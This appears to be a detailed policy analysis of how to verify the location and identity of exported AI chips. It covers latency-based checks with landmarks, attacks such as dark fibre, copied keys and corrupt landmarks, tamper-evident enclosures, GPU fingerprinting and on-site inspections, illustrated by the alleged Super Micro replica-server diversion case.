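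Such a rule should allow for occasional failures, because even chips that are where they should be will sometimes fail. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only after a consistent pattern of suspicious readings. Repeating the measurements works well against congestion, but it does not help where the internet provider routinely sends domestic traffic through another country, as some do in places with less developed networks. A data centre with 10,000 chips behind such a provider could fail every day even if no chip had moved. The chips would probably all fail together because they share a connection, so one bad route may cause all 10,000 failures. The best remedy is a landmark connected directly to the same provider.

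The design document also suggests that, once the system has proved accurate, chips could slow down or switch off after repeatedly failing the location check. The Chip Security Act would not require this. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, quotes a clause that rules out reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which limits what a chip can do outside a set area. Under the current bill, a failed check would most naturally lead to a report to BIS, and then perhaps an inspection.

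### Fast links can mislead calibrated estimates

Ordinary internet traffic is much slower than the formula allows, because cables follow coasts and roads and every router adds delay. The formula therefore gives a safe but loose upper limit on a chip's distance. For a chip 30 km away, that limit may be 400 km.

Designers calibrate the system to get a tighter estimate. The landmarks ping one another and record each delay with the known distance, and the designers fit a curve to these records that gives a maximum distance for any delay. The unsigned design follows a 2024 paper by Peiyao Sheng and colleagues and sets the curve above about 95% of the recorded distances, so the other 5% exceed the curve's maximum. If such errors were independent, ten landmarks would have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of producing at least one circle that wrongly excludes the chip's true position. Sheng's method can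 tolerate some wrong circles, but it produces a probable region, which a court or licensing officer should not mistake for a physical limit.

An adversary can also exploit the calibration. Dark fibre is spare cable that a company or a state can lease for its own traffic, and it avoids most of the congestion and routing delay built into the calibration curve. If ordinary traffic around Singapore covers 60 km for each millisecond of round trip, a 20-millisecond round trip gives a calibrated limit of 1,200 km, but over a direct private line the reply could have come from 2,000 km away. Radio and satellite signals travel at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, which raises the possible distance to 3,000 km, farther than Hong Kong.

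Where the locations to be ruled out are far enough from the landmark, the verifier can avoid the problem by using the strict limit. A signal needs more than 17 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to Hong Kong and back, even in a vacuum. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the round trip takes about 13 milliseconds at the same speed. If the Singapore landmark accepts only replies that arrive within 10 milliseconds, a chip in either place cannot pass, whatever cable or satellite it uses. A chip that really is in Johor should still reply well within the limit.

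Supporters of the method rely partly on the number of chips a cheat would have to disguise. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are easier to spoof than tamper-proof hardware, but calls them a cheap deterrent for large data centres, whose owners would have to spoof many thousands of chips. That holds for attacks that take work on each chip, such as extracting its key, but not for a dark-fibre line, which can serve a whole hall and so costs less per chip as the site grows. According to the unsigned design, few people are likely to have the money and skill for such a link. That is a reasonable assumption about brokers, but less so about a state-linked buyer of 10,000 chips.

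### What the accuracy figures measure

According to Voltgrid News, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best. The Center for AI Safety claims about 50 miles. The unsigned design gives a median error of under 100 km, or about 60 miles. These figures describe different things, so they contradict each other less than they seem to.

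| Figure | Given by | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 32 km (20 miles) | CSET, cited by Voltgrid News | Best case |
| 79 km and 298 km | *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* | Distance limits for a B200 and an older V100 |
| About 80 km (50 miles) | Center for AI Safety | General claim in a campaign for the bill |
| Median error under 100 km | The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* | Test by Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz (2022), with 80 landmarks in Europe |
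| Similar to the European result | The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* | Test by Sheng and colleagues (2024), with 450 landmarks in the United States |
| 10 to 1,000 km | IAPS | Range across delay-based methods |

Under the formula, CSET's best-case limit of 32 km corresponds to a round trip of about a third of a millisecond in fibre. To reach that limit without calibration, the verifier would need a landmark in or near the same city as the chip, an almost direct cable and a very precise figure for the signing time.

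The 60-mile figure is a median, so half of the errors in that test were larger. It also comes from Europe, where internet connections are dense and fairly direct, so it is a weak basis for a claim about Johor. The second test was in the United States. Both tests located ordinary computers on the internet, so neither had to account for a GPU's signing time. The design document says that accuracy in the countries that import the chips still needs testing.

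The B200 and V100 results are more useful here because they involve AI chips. The B200 was in a region with many landmarks, while the nearest honest landmark to the V100 was farther away, so the V100's limit was almost four times as large. A regulator assessing how accurate a check will be at a given site should therefore ask how far away the nearest landmark is. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that a landmark very close to the chip can make the measurement very precise. Once the landmark is close enough, though, precision is limited by uncertainty in the signing time. One millisecond of that uncertainty makes the distance uncertain by 100 km, however close the landmark is.

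### The prototype, the servers and the cost

Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the system has worked on Nvidia's H100 chips, and Grunewald had mentioned a successful demonstration to Transformer in September 2025. They do not say who built it or how accurate it is. The prototype is good evidence that an H100 can take part in the exchange, but not that the system would withstand an operator who wanted to cheat, which is the question Congress is arguing about.

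The H100 can sign statements about itself when it runs in confidential-computing mode, even though Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service offers no attestation for that generation. The limitation is therefore probably in the service, not the chip. If so, a software update could bring older chips already in use into a location scheme. James Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he did not think the update would be much work for Nvidia (*Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

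AI Frontiers also says that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. The American test used 450 for one country, so "good" must mean something coarser worldwide. But export control does not need even coverage. Only a nearby landmark can produce a short reply time, so landmarks should be close to the licensed data centres. Under the unsigned design, the first landmarks would go in countries that import many chips, and more would be added near the borders of restricted countries. They would run on servers rented from existing cloud companies, preferably in data centres that connect directly to local internet providers, because a cloud company's private network can add delay.

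Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and that the landmark servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. They cite the IAPS report for these figures, though its summary gives a cost of less than $1 million to set up a solution and maintain it for several years. The difference may come from the size of the network. The higher estimate works out at $5,000 to $25,000 per server per year for 500 landmarks, while a small pilot around a few countries would need far fewer servers. Neither estimate covers the staff who would follow up failed checks, and those staff could easily cost more than the servers.

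### Chips that cannot answer

A chip cannot respond until it is installed, so the timing check, like Fleet Intelligence, misses any diversion between export and installation, as Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge. A deadline would narrow this gap. If every exported chip had to respond to a landmark near its declared site within 90 days, a broker who shipped 500 chips to Shenzhen would be caught on day 91, because the chips would not have responded. That would be too late to prevent the diversion, but BIS would know the buyer's name and have a reason to stop the next order.

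Installed chips also go offline for legitimate reasons, such as when they break down or their owner resells or retires them. The unsigned design would sensibly have owners report resales and retirements, but owners could use any accepted explanation to hide a sale. For example, an operator who had sold 300 chips could report them as broken. The timing check cannot test that claim, so someone has to ask to see the broken chips.

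With monthly checks, a chip could work in a forbidden place for up to a month before it missed one, and for longer if the verifier waits for a pattern of failures before acting. Few smugglers would fly racks of servers back to Malaysia every month to pass the check, so monthly checks are probably frequent enough to catch permanent moves.

Location is harder to check near a border. The unsigned design document names the boundaries between Taiwan and China and between South and North Korea as difficult cases. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, and light in a vacuum makes the round trip in under 0.9 milliseconds. Central Seoul is only about 50 km from North Korea, a round trip of a third of a millisecond. Small uncertainties in the signing time would hide such differences, and calibration brings back the problem of fast links. The document suggests denser landmarks or authenticated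 signals from Galileo, the European satellite system. Authenticated signals are hard to forge, but the operator would control the antenna and could in principle put it at the licensed site and relay the genuine signals to chips elsewhere.

### When an adversary controls a landmark

All of this assumes that the landmarks' reported timings are true. An adversary who controls a landmark can invent its timings and doesn't need dark fibre. A smuggler would benefit from a falsely short time, which makes the chip appear closer to the landmark than it is, whereas a falsely long time only enlarges the circle of possible locations.

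Suppose the smuggler controls one of five landmarks around Johor, and the chip is in Shenzhen. The corrupt landmark reports a delay of 2 milliseconds, while the four honest ones measure 30 or more. The honest landmarks' circles are large enough to include Johor, so all five circles overlap there and a simple overlap rule would place the chip at the licensed site. An honest landmark in Hong Kong might not expose the fraud either, because the smuggler can delay the chip's replies to it.

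The verifier can fix this by requiring several short times. If an adversary might control up to *k* landmarks, short times from *k* + 1 landmarks must include at least one from an honest landmark, and one honest short time is enough to show that the chip is nearby. To guard against two corrupt landmarks among the five around Johor, the verifier would require three short times. The method of Sheng and colleagues is likewise designed to stay accurate when some landmarks are corrupt. The unsigned design would also run the measuring software in secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor that can prove which program they are running.

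The landmarks also have to be where their owner says they are. A rented server listed in Singapore but running in Guangzhou would measure short delays to chips in southern China, making them appear to be near Singapore. Timing signals between landmarks, which is already done for calibration, can reveal a false location.

### Who should run the landmarks

Counting corrupt landmarks helps only if they can be corrupted separately. If one company owns all five servers around Johor, an employee with the right password may control them all, and then no voting rule will help.

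EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence now uses communications latency to assess whether chips are at authorised locations. If it works like the version that Nvidia demonstrated in 2025, Nvidia runs the landmarks, as chip manufacturers would under Avellar and Grunewald's plan. This arrangement is the quickest to set up, because the manufacturer has to write the firmware anyway and knows how long its chips take to sign. But it also lets the company that sells the chips set the maximum accepted delay. The seller could raise that limit from 10 to 30 milliseconds to spare customers some false alarms, which would let chips in Hong Kong pass as chips in Johor. Outsiders would notice only if they could see the limit and the raw timings.

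An independent firm has less reason to care whether a particular chip passes, but it still has commercial interests. GeoComply sells location checks and co-wrote a policy report with ASF, *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, which predicts that location verification would probably become the main monitoring technique under the Chip Security Act, even though the bill would also accept physical inspections. GeoComply's *Location verification for export controls* advertises delay-based checks to exporters' compliance teams and offers them demonstrations. The firm may well be right about the technology, but it gains if the law requires its service, and the exporters who would pay for it may prefer a supplier that raises few alarms. Its accuracy claims therefore need the same outside testing as Nvidia's.

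A government could run the landmarks itself, and cost is not much of an obstacle. Even the higher estimate of $12.5 million a year is about 5% of BIS's 2026 budget. BIS would see the raw timings as they came in, without waiting for a customer's report. The drawback is political, because foreign operators would have to open their firewalls to an American enforcement agency, and some host governments might forbid it. BIS is also short of technical staff and would probably hire a contractor, perhaps one of the firms that sell the service.

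A mixed network looks better than any of these alone. Nvidia could run most of the landmarks, while an auditor and BIS each rented a few near the largest sites. A chip would pass only if it had short response times to landmarks from at least two of the three operators. At the per-server cost above, three extra landmarks in Singapore would cost $15,000 to $75,000 a year, which is little compared with the cost of a hall of 10,000 chips. Nvidia would have to publish the minimum signing time for each chip model and let its chips answer landmarks it does not own.

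The auditor could then measure how often the system is wrong by placing a few dozen test chips at sites known only to the auditor. Some would be near their declared locations and others hundreds of kilometres away, with a few of the distant ones on a fast private line. BIS could judge the system's reliability in Johor better from the share of misplaced chips that passed than from a median error measured in Europe.

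## Checking that the right chip answered

A fast reply shows that something near the landmark signed the challenge. It identifies the licensed chip only if no other machine holds that chip's secret key. The operator owns the chip, controls the building and can work on the hardware for years without supervision, so anyone designing a tracking system has to assume that the operator may try to copy the key.

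Suppose the Malaysian operator copies the keys of 3,000 of its 10,000 chips, sends those chips to Shenzhen and loads the keys onto a computer in Johor. When the Singapore landmark challenges one of the missing chips, the computer signs the reply and it arrives on time. Extra landmarks would not expose the fraud, because the machine that replies is in Johor. Signing takes very little computing, so one ordinary server without AI chips could answer for all 3,000.

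*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts theft of the chip's key among the main attacks on location checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls protection of the key the main security issue for checks that rely on the chip's own reply. The IAPS report *Location Verification for AI Chips* assumes that the chip can keep its key secret and leaves the details to later research.

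IAPS says the protection the key needs depends on the adversary. Basic security is enough against an American technology company that would spend little on cheating and is very afraid of being caught. Exceptionally secure hardware or software is needed against a shell company that will spend heavily as long as nobody finds out. Against a state that does not mind being caught, IAPS asks for provable security.

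### Whom confidential computing protects

Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already hold a suitable key, because confidential computing needs one. Nvidia built confidential computing for customers such as a hospital that rents GPUs and does not want the cloud company to read its patients' records. Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) sets out the feature's goals. The cloud company's system should be unable to read or alter the customer's code and data, and someone using simple eavesdropping devices on the connections between components should learn nothing.

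According to the white paper, the feature is meant to resist software attacks, basic physical attacks and the reinstallation of old software, but not "sophisticated physical attacks".

This is a reasonable limit for the hospital. A cloud company could in principle take a GPU to a laboratory, but it would risk its business for one customer's data. Nertney and Mandakolathur also mention restricted entry and vetted technicians as part of a secure data centre. In compute tracking, the adversary employs the technicians, so it can remove a chip from the rack and spend months on it with the kind of laboratory equipment that manufacturers use to find faults in their own chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that such equipment is becoming cheaper.

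Denial of service is out of scope too, since whoever runs the machine can always unplug it. Unplugging it would interrupt the hospital's work. In a tracker, it would mean that the chip doesn't answer, which is why the deadlines discussed earlier matter.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the technology still needs research and development before a regulator could use it to verify what AI chips are doing. One reason it gives, that confidential computing does not yet support several GPUs working together, is out of date. Nvidia's white paper had already described modes for up to eight GPUs, and Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* now advertises support for whole racks of Vera Rubin chips. Neither advance helps much with identifying a chip, because protecting more GPUs from eavesdropping does not make any one chip's key harder to extract in a laboratory.

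### What the attacks of 2025 put in doubt

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on the secure enclaves in server processors: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. The first two worked only on servers with an older type of memory, but TEE.fail works on current ones. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that TEE.fail requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. A data-centre operator already has both, which an outside hacker would struggle to get. SC Media describes the equipment needed as cheap and available off the shelf.

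The TEE.fail researchers extracted cryptographic keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors, not from Nvidia's GPUs. But they told SecurityWeek that their attack also breaks GPU attestation, because Nvidia's confidential computing depends on first trusting a protected area of the server's main processor.

*TEE.fail* (2025) reports Intel's reply that the research did not change its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. According to SC Media, AMD takes the same view and neither company plans a fix. Schneier objects that enclaves are supposed to guard against exactly this kind of attacker, one with physical access. He has a point about how companies sell the technology, but a regulator cannot rely on a chip maker to stop an attack it has declared out of scope.

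How much these attacks weaken location checks depends on which key signs the timed message. If the GPU signs with its own key, the attacks do not directly break the check, because nobody extracted that key. If the verifier relies on the main processor to identify the attached GPU, an operator with a stolen processor key could fake a report of a GPU that isn't there. A regulator should ask the supplier which design it uses.

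The landmarks are also vulnerable to attack. The unsigned design described earlier would protect their measuring software with secure enclaves on rented servers, but anyone with access to the cloud company's data centre might be able to attack the enclaves. This is another reason to require short reply times from landmarks that belong to different operators.

### Defences that work on today's chips

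Engineers can make copying a key harder or less useful in several ways. Some require only a change of software or procedure, while others require a new generation of chips.

| Defence | On chips already sold | When it could be available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Key that never leaves the chip | Yes, on Hopper and Blackwell, but of unknown strength against a laboratory | Now; stronger protection needs a new chip design |
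| Block on old firmware | Yes, if the chip has protected memory for a version number | Now on chips that have it |
| Revocation of exposed keys | Yes | Now |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Possible as an addition | After testing on AI chips |
| Separate secure processor, added later | Possible | Under two years to design and test one version, by a 2024 estimate |
| Separate secure processor, built in | No | 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older chips at the frontier |

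Nvidia permanently sets each GPU's key in the hardware during manufacture, and the chip signs with that key without releasing it to software. This defends well against remote hackers. It might not protect the key from an attacker with the chip in a laboratory, and Scher and Thiergart wrote that it was unclear how well the H100's key is secured.

Every chip has a different key, so an operator would have to repeat the extraction for each one. If a skilled team needed a day per chip, extracting 3,000 keys would take more than eight years, and the chips would be obsolete before the team finished. At one hour per chip, working round the clock, it would take about four months. The time and money needed for each repeat extraction therefore matter more than the difficulty of the first. Someone who copied the keys at the factory would avoid this work, so an auditor should also check how the manufacturer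 generates keys and whether it keeps copies.

The key's security depends on the firmware that uses it. Secure boot, a feature of Nvidia's chips, refuses firmware without the manufacturer's signature. But an old version with a known security hole still has a valid signature, and an operator might reinstall it to exploit the hole. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe the standard remedy, in which the chip stores a version number in protected memory and rejects older firmware. They warn that physical attacks can defeat secure boot on some devices. Another risk is that anyone who controls the manufacturer's signing authority can approve firmware that misuses the key.

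If someone does steal a key, the verifier can revoke it by adding it to a list of keys it no longer accepts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that revocation is a common function of cryptographic systems and stops a stolen key from being a permanent weakness. Detecting the theft is harder, since the original chip may work normally after somebody copies its key. The best clue would be replies using the same key from two distant places at about the same time, but a careful operator would avoid this by keeping the original chip offline or stopping it from answering.

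Revocation also affects honest owners. If researchers found a cheap way to extract keys from any H100, the verifier would have to stop trusting all H100s, including those that had never moved. The owners could not install new keys, because the old ones are part of the hardware. Their chips would have to be inspected in person or identified some other way.

### Seals and enclosures

A sealed enclosure can protect the chip itself. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish between tamper-resistant hardware, which costs more to break into than some attackers can afford, and tamper-evident hardware, on which an inspector can quickly and cheaply detect an attack. They reserve "tamper-proof" for hardware that no relevant attacker has the means to break.

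An intact tamper-evident seal would give an inspector good reason to trust the replies that the chip has sent since the last visit, while a broken one would cast doubt on all of them, even if the chip was back in its rack. Tamper evidence does not prevent an operator from copying a key. It also works only if somebody checks the seals, though the inspector could check a random sample. If the operator had opened 500 of 10,000 enclosures, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verification, because an operator could not tamper with large numbers of chips undetected.

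Some enclosures also respond to an attack. Banks and other businesses already use security modules that delete their keys when somebody opens them, and a US government standard, FIPS 140, sets levels of physical protection for such devices. O'Gara and colleagues suggest extending the standard to AI hardware. But much of the existing research concerns smart cards and other low-power devices. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure has to let heat escape while still keeping tools out.

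False alarms could be expensive. If each enclosure wrongly reported an attack only once in a hundred years, a hall of 10,000 would still have about 100 false alarms a year, or two a week. The owner would lose a key and perhaps a working chip each time. Ordinary repairs would also be harder, because technicians could not open the enclosure without breaking the seal.

An electronic alarm also needs power, including during shipping, when chips are most likely to go missing. Either a battery or an enclosure that generates the key from its own tiny physical irregularities would solve this. Opening such an enclosure changes the irregularities, so the device can no longer produce the key. O'Gara and colleagues present these enclosures as a subject for research on AI chips, not a finished product.

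### A separate secure processor

The most ambitious proposal, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), puts a second, simpler processor in a secure enclosure with the AI chip and its memory to monitor the chip's work. This guarantee processor can sign statements about that work without revealing it. Tampering wipes the signing key and, if the parties have chosen this option, blows microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*.

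Petrie and Aarne say that a system doesn't need the self-destruct option if it only verifies past behaviour. The option becomes necessary when an owner makes promises about how it will use the chips in future, because the owner could otherwise break the enclosure openly and carry on computing.

A foreign buyer will want to know who else can trigger that response. The designers would keep the tamper detector separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could set it off remotely. They would publish the design for outsiders to examine, and any update would need approval from enough of the agreed parties. With today's chips, a foreign buyer has to trust Nvidia on all these points.

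The best place for the new processor is inside the AI chip, where an attacker would find it hardest to separate the two. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding it to all the leading designs would take one to four years. Based on data from Epoch AI, they allow another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful at the frontier of AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturers start work. If they started in January 2027, the changeover would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. The older chips would still work, and smugglers might still want them.

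Retrofitting would be quicker. A third party could replace an existing component, such as the card that connects the server to the network, with one that includes the guarantee processor. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought one version could probably be designed and tested in less than two years. That time has passed, and in September 2026 Avellar and Grunewald did not include it among the methods that could be ready within about a year. A retrofitted part is also easier to separate from the chip it is meant to monitor, so both would need to be inside a strong enclosure.

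Firmware would be faster still, but it relies on the limited security already in the chip, and the chip designer would almost certainly have to sign the update.

### Recognising a chip without its key

A different approach is to recognise the chip by physical features that nobody can copy onto another machine. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tested a way to do this with software alone.

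A GPU contains many processing units that work in parallel. Tee and Happel's program makes them race to add one to a shared counter. Each unit records the number it found, which shows its place in the order of arrival. Tiny manufacturing differences affect this order, so it differs between chips of the same model but stays fairly similar when the same chip repeats the race. The program runs many rounds and combines the results into a fingerprint.

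If each chip had only one fingerprint, a decoy could record it and replay it. The program therefore starts from a number, called a seed, that determines which part of each unit is used in a round and how long it waits, so a new seed produces a new fingerprint.

Before a chip goes on sale, the manufacturer would register it by running the program with many random seeds and storing the fingerprints. Later, a landmark would send the chip one of the unused seeds. The chip would run the program and return its fingerprint, and the verifier would compare this with the stored ones by adding up the differences. The landmark would also time the reply, as in the ordinary location check.

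Tee and Happel tried the program on 24 Nvidia H200s rented through a cloud marketplace. They ran it ten times per chip with each of two seeds, making 480 runs. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the registration and tested the other two against all the registered fingerprints, repeating this for the different ways of dividing the runs. The closest match was the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%), compared with about 4% for a random guess. When they used the better match from a pair of runs, they identified the right chip every time (interval 98.5% to 100%).

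The program achieved this result without special equipment. In a further test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, the fingerprints also differed clearly from seed to seed, as the scheme requires.

However, Tee and Happel's task was easier than a regulator's would be. They knew that every fingerprint came from one of 24 registered chips and had to work out which. A regulator has to decide whether a reply came from the declared chip or from something else. Finding the closest match isn't enough, because even a decoy's reply will have one, so the regulator also needs a limit on how different a fingerprint may be before it fails. That limit cannot be very strict, since the fingerprints of a single chip occasionally varied a lot from run to run.

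If 1.2% of honest chips failed a single test, 120 of the 10,000 chips in Malaysia would fail each round. Even with paired runs, the lower end of the interval allows for 150 failures. The true figure could be higher, because two similar chips are more likely to turn up among 10,000 than among 24.

### Why 2.9 seconds is too long

Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which is a serious problem for location checks. If the running time varies by 1%, the uncertainty is 29 milliseconds. Each millisecond of round trip in fibre corresponds to 100 km of distance, so the location could be wrong by up to about 2,900 km, more than the distance from Singapore to Hong Kong. Tee and Happel do not report how much the time varied, though they recognise that an adversary could hide extra distance in the variation.

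The operator wouldn't need to extract anything, because a computer in Johor could forward the seed to the real chip in Shenzhen and pass the fingerprint back. The detour would add at least about 26 milliseconds, less than 1% of the running time. An adversary who found a way to run the program 5% faster would gain 145 milliseconds, enough for a signal to reach a chip 14,500 km away and return.

To keep the error under 400 km, the verifier would have to know the running time to within 4 milliseconds, or about 0.14%. A shorter program would reduce the error to about 29 km if a run took 29 milliseconds and still varied by 1%. But a shorter run has fewer rounds of the race, which probably makes the fingerprint less distinctive. Testing is needed to find out whether a program can be both fast and accurate enough.

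The fingerprint itself has to arrive quickly, because the computer in Johor could answer an ordinary timing message sent alongside it.

Registration takes longer if a chip will be checked more often. One check a month for five years would use up 60 seeds. At eight runs per seed, registration would take about 23 minutes, which a factory could manage. But if five landmarks each sent 20 challenges a month, as the unsigned design might require, the chip would need 6,000 seeds and about 39 hours of registration. A chip that has already been sold has no registered fingerprints, so someone trustworthy would have to confirm which chip it was and then register it in place.

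The stored fingerprints would also need strict protection. Unlike the public keys used in attestation, they are the correct answers to every future challenge. A thief who copied the database could program a decoy to give those answers, which would undo much of the benefit of getting rid of the key.

Tee and Happel list other risks they have not tested. Fingerprints may drift as a chip ages, heats up, is moved or restarts. An adversary might also learn to simulate a chip well enough to produce its fingerprint without having the chip. They suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an adversary who had broken the known ones could still be caught by a new one. But somebody would have to register the chips with each program before it could be used to check them.

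### What a laboratory would have to test

An independent laboratory could settle much of this by attacking the hardware as a determined owner would. It should buy its chips through ordinary dealers, so that the manufacturer cannot select them, and try to extract keys from several of each model. The most useful results would be how much time and money each extra chip took after the first success, whether the chip still worked afterwards, and whether the attack left a mark that an inspector would notice. The laboratory should also try to install every old firmware version that has a valid signature.

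Enclosures need a different test. The laboratory could open some, reseal them as well as it can, mix them with untouched ones and ask inspectors to identify the opened ones. It would also have to use a few hundred enclosures in a working data centre for months to count the false alarms.

Testing fingerprinting would require thousands of GPUs of the same model, measured at different temperatures, after shipping, and again a year or two later. A separate team with the program's full code should try to make the program run faster or to imitate a chip the team does not have. The laboratory should also put decoys into a live location check without telling the operator of the landmarks, and report how many decoys passed.

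Outside researchers have done some of this work. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an academic study of Nvidia's confidential computing, tested whether data remained protected as it moved between the server's processor and the GPU, and its findings went to Nvidia's security team. But it used Nvidia's own threat model, which excludes attacks by an owner with a laboratory. The TEE.fail researchers tested that kind of attack and succeeded against Intel's and AMD's processors. Neither result gives the cost of extracting the key from an H100 or a B200, and Tee and Happel describe that extraction only as a possibility. A government or commercial laboratory may have confidential results, but a regulator cannot rely on tests it has not seen.

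Nvidia's cooperation would make the work much easier because its system is proprietary and complex. O'Gara and colleagues expect testing protections on real AI chips to be difficult without the designers' help. They suggest starting with reprogrammable chips as a stand-in. Testers could use these to try out enclosures and alarms, but not to learn how well Nvidia protects its keys.

A laboratory would also have to repeat its tests, because attack methods improve and the equipment gets cheaper, while the key in an H100 stays the same for as long as the chip is in use. If extracting a key cost $50,000 per chip in 2027, few smugglers would bother, but a new technique could cut that to $500 a few years later. The regulator would then need to know which chips still depended on the old protection and who could inspect them in person.

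## Inspecting the data centre

An on-site inspector can open a rack, unplug it and switch it back on, which no remote check allows. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective, but also as the most intrusive of their ten methods and too labour-intensive for routine use. Reading the labels is not enough, because the dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly carried serial-number stickers.

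### A visit, step by step

Suppose BIS or an outside auditor inspects the imaginary data centre in Malaysia, which has 10,000 licensed chips in 1,250 servers of eight chips each. Under Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the operator first sends the export licence, its end-use statement, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, and the shipping and receiving logs. It also sends the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors.

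Before travelling, inspectors can use these papers to check whether the building could run the declared machines. At 700 watts each, 10,000 H200s need 7 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the server. A site with a 3-megawatt connection cannot be running them all at full power, even if its inventory lists them.

On arrival, the inspectors check their hosts' identities against the list of names they received. A dishonest operator could have put an impostor on that list, so the inspectors should also call each host's employer, using a phone number they found themselves.

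The inspectors then choose which servers to test. Once they are in the building, they should draw rack positions at random from the map and go straight to them. The operator may need an hour to move customers' work off the chosen machines, and an inspector should stay beside the racks in the meantime.

At each server, the inspectors compare the serial numbers with the list, look for labels that have been removed and reattached, and check that the machine works. Lights and fans are easy to fake, so the best proof is a signed attestation from each GPU. An inspector can disconnect the server's network cables, plug in a laptop and send the challenge from there, so that the server can't forward it over a cable to a real chip in Shenzhen. A copied key would still work, as the previous section explained, but the operator would also have to put something in the server that looks like eight GPUs.

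The inspectors take timestamped, geotagged photographs and screenshots of the inventory records. Their report lists the serial numbers they checked, any discrepancies, the operator's explanations and any follow-up they recommend. Avellar and Grunewald propose storing all this in a BIS database for use in later inspections and licence renewals.

### How many servers to test

Suppose 5% of the servers, about 62 of the 1,250, are dummies, and that testing a dummy always reveals it. One random test has a 95% chance of picking a real server, so the chance that *n* tests all miss the dummies is 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% at *n* = 59, so 59 random tests find at least one dummy with 95% probability. The number of tests needed hardly depends on the size of the hall, and 59 would also be enough for 100,000 servers with the same share of dummies.

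If the inspectors only read labels, and nine in ten dummies pass, each check has a 0.5% chance of exposing the fraud. They would need about 600 checks, nearly half the hall, for the same 95% chance of exposing it. A power-on test with attestation is therefore the better use of their time unless it takes more than ten times as long as reading a label.

Even 600 is optimistic, because the calculation treats each dummy as a separate chance to notice something wrong. If one person prepared all the labels with the same care, an inspector who is fooled by the first will probably be fooled by the rest.

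The arithmetic also fails if the operator influences which servers are tested, because the operator could steer inspectors to some of the 1,188 real ones. Small diversions are hard to find even with a perfect test. If only 12 servers were dummies, standing in for just under 100 chips, the inspectors would have to test about 275 of the 1,250.

### The Super Micro replicas

The indictment unsealed in March 2026 charges three men associated with Super Micro: Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia posed as the end user of the servers and sent them on to China in unmarked boxes. Prosecutors allege that the defendants then put thousands of non-working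 replicas where the real servers were supposed to be. Some stood in a rented warehouse for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, and the group allegedly reused some of these for the Commerce Department's inspection in December.

The alleged preparations included more than the replicas. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro's compliance staff held up shipments and started audits as the orders grew. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly also arranged a "friendly" auditor, helped manage what auditors could see, and helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data-centre space. Citing the indictment, Avellar and Grunewald add that one of the defendants posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection.

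The replicas in the alleged scheme did not work, so if all the real servers had gone, unpacking one box at random and plugging it in would probably have exposed the scheme. Even if half the real servers had still been there, testing five boxes at random would have had a 97% chance of finding a replica. Calling the law firm could have exposed the impostor, and calling the landlord could have exposed the false leases.

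None of this requires new technology, but it takes effort. An eight-GPU server can weigh more than 100 kg, and a warehouse may not have a suitable power supply, so an inspector with one day and a long list has good reason to check only the labels. Comparing photographs would be easier. If the December inspector had seen pictures from the August audit, they might have spotted the replicas by noticing a familiar scratch beside a new serial number. Avellar and Grunewald's database would make such comparisons possible if companies had to submit their own audits to it.

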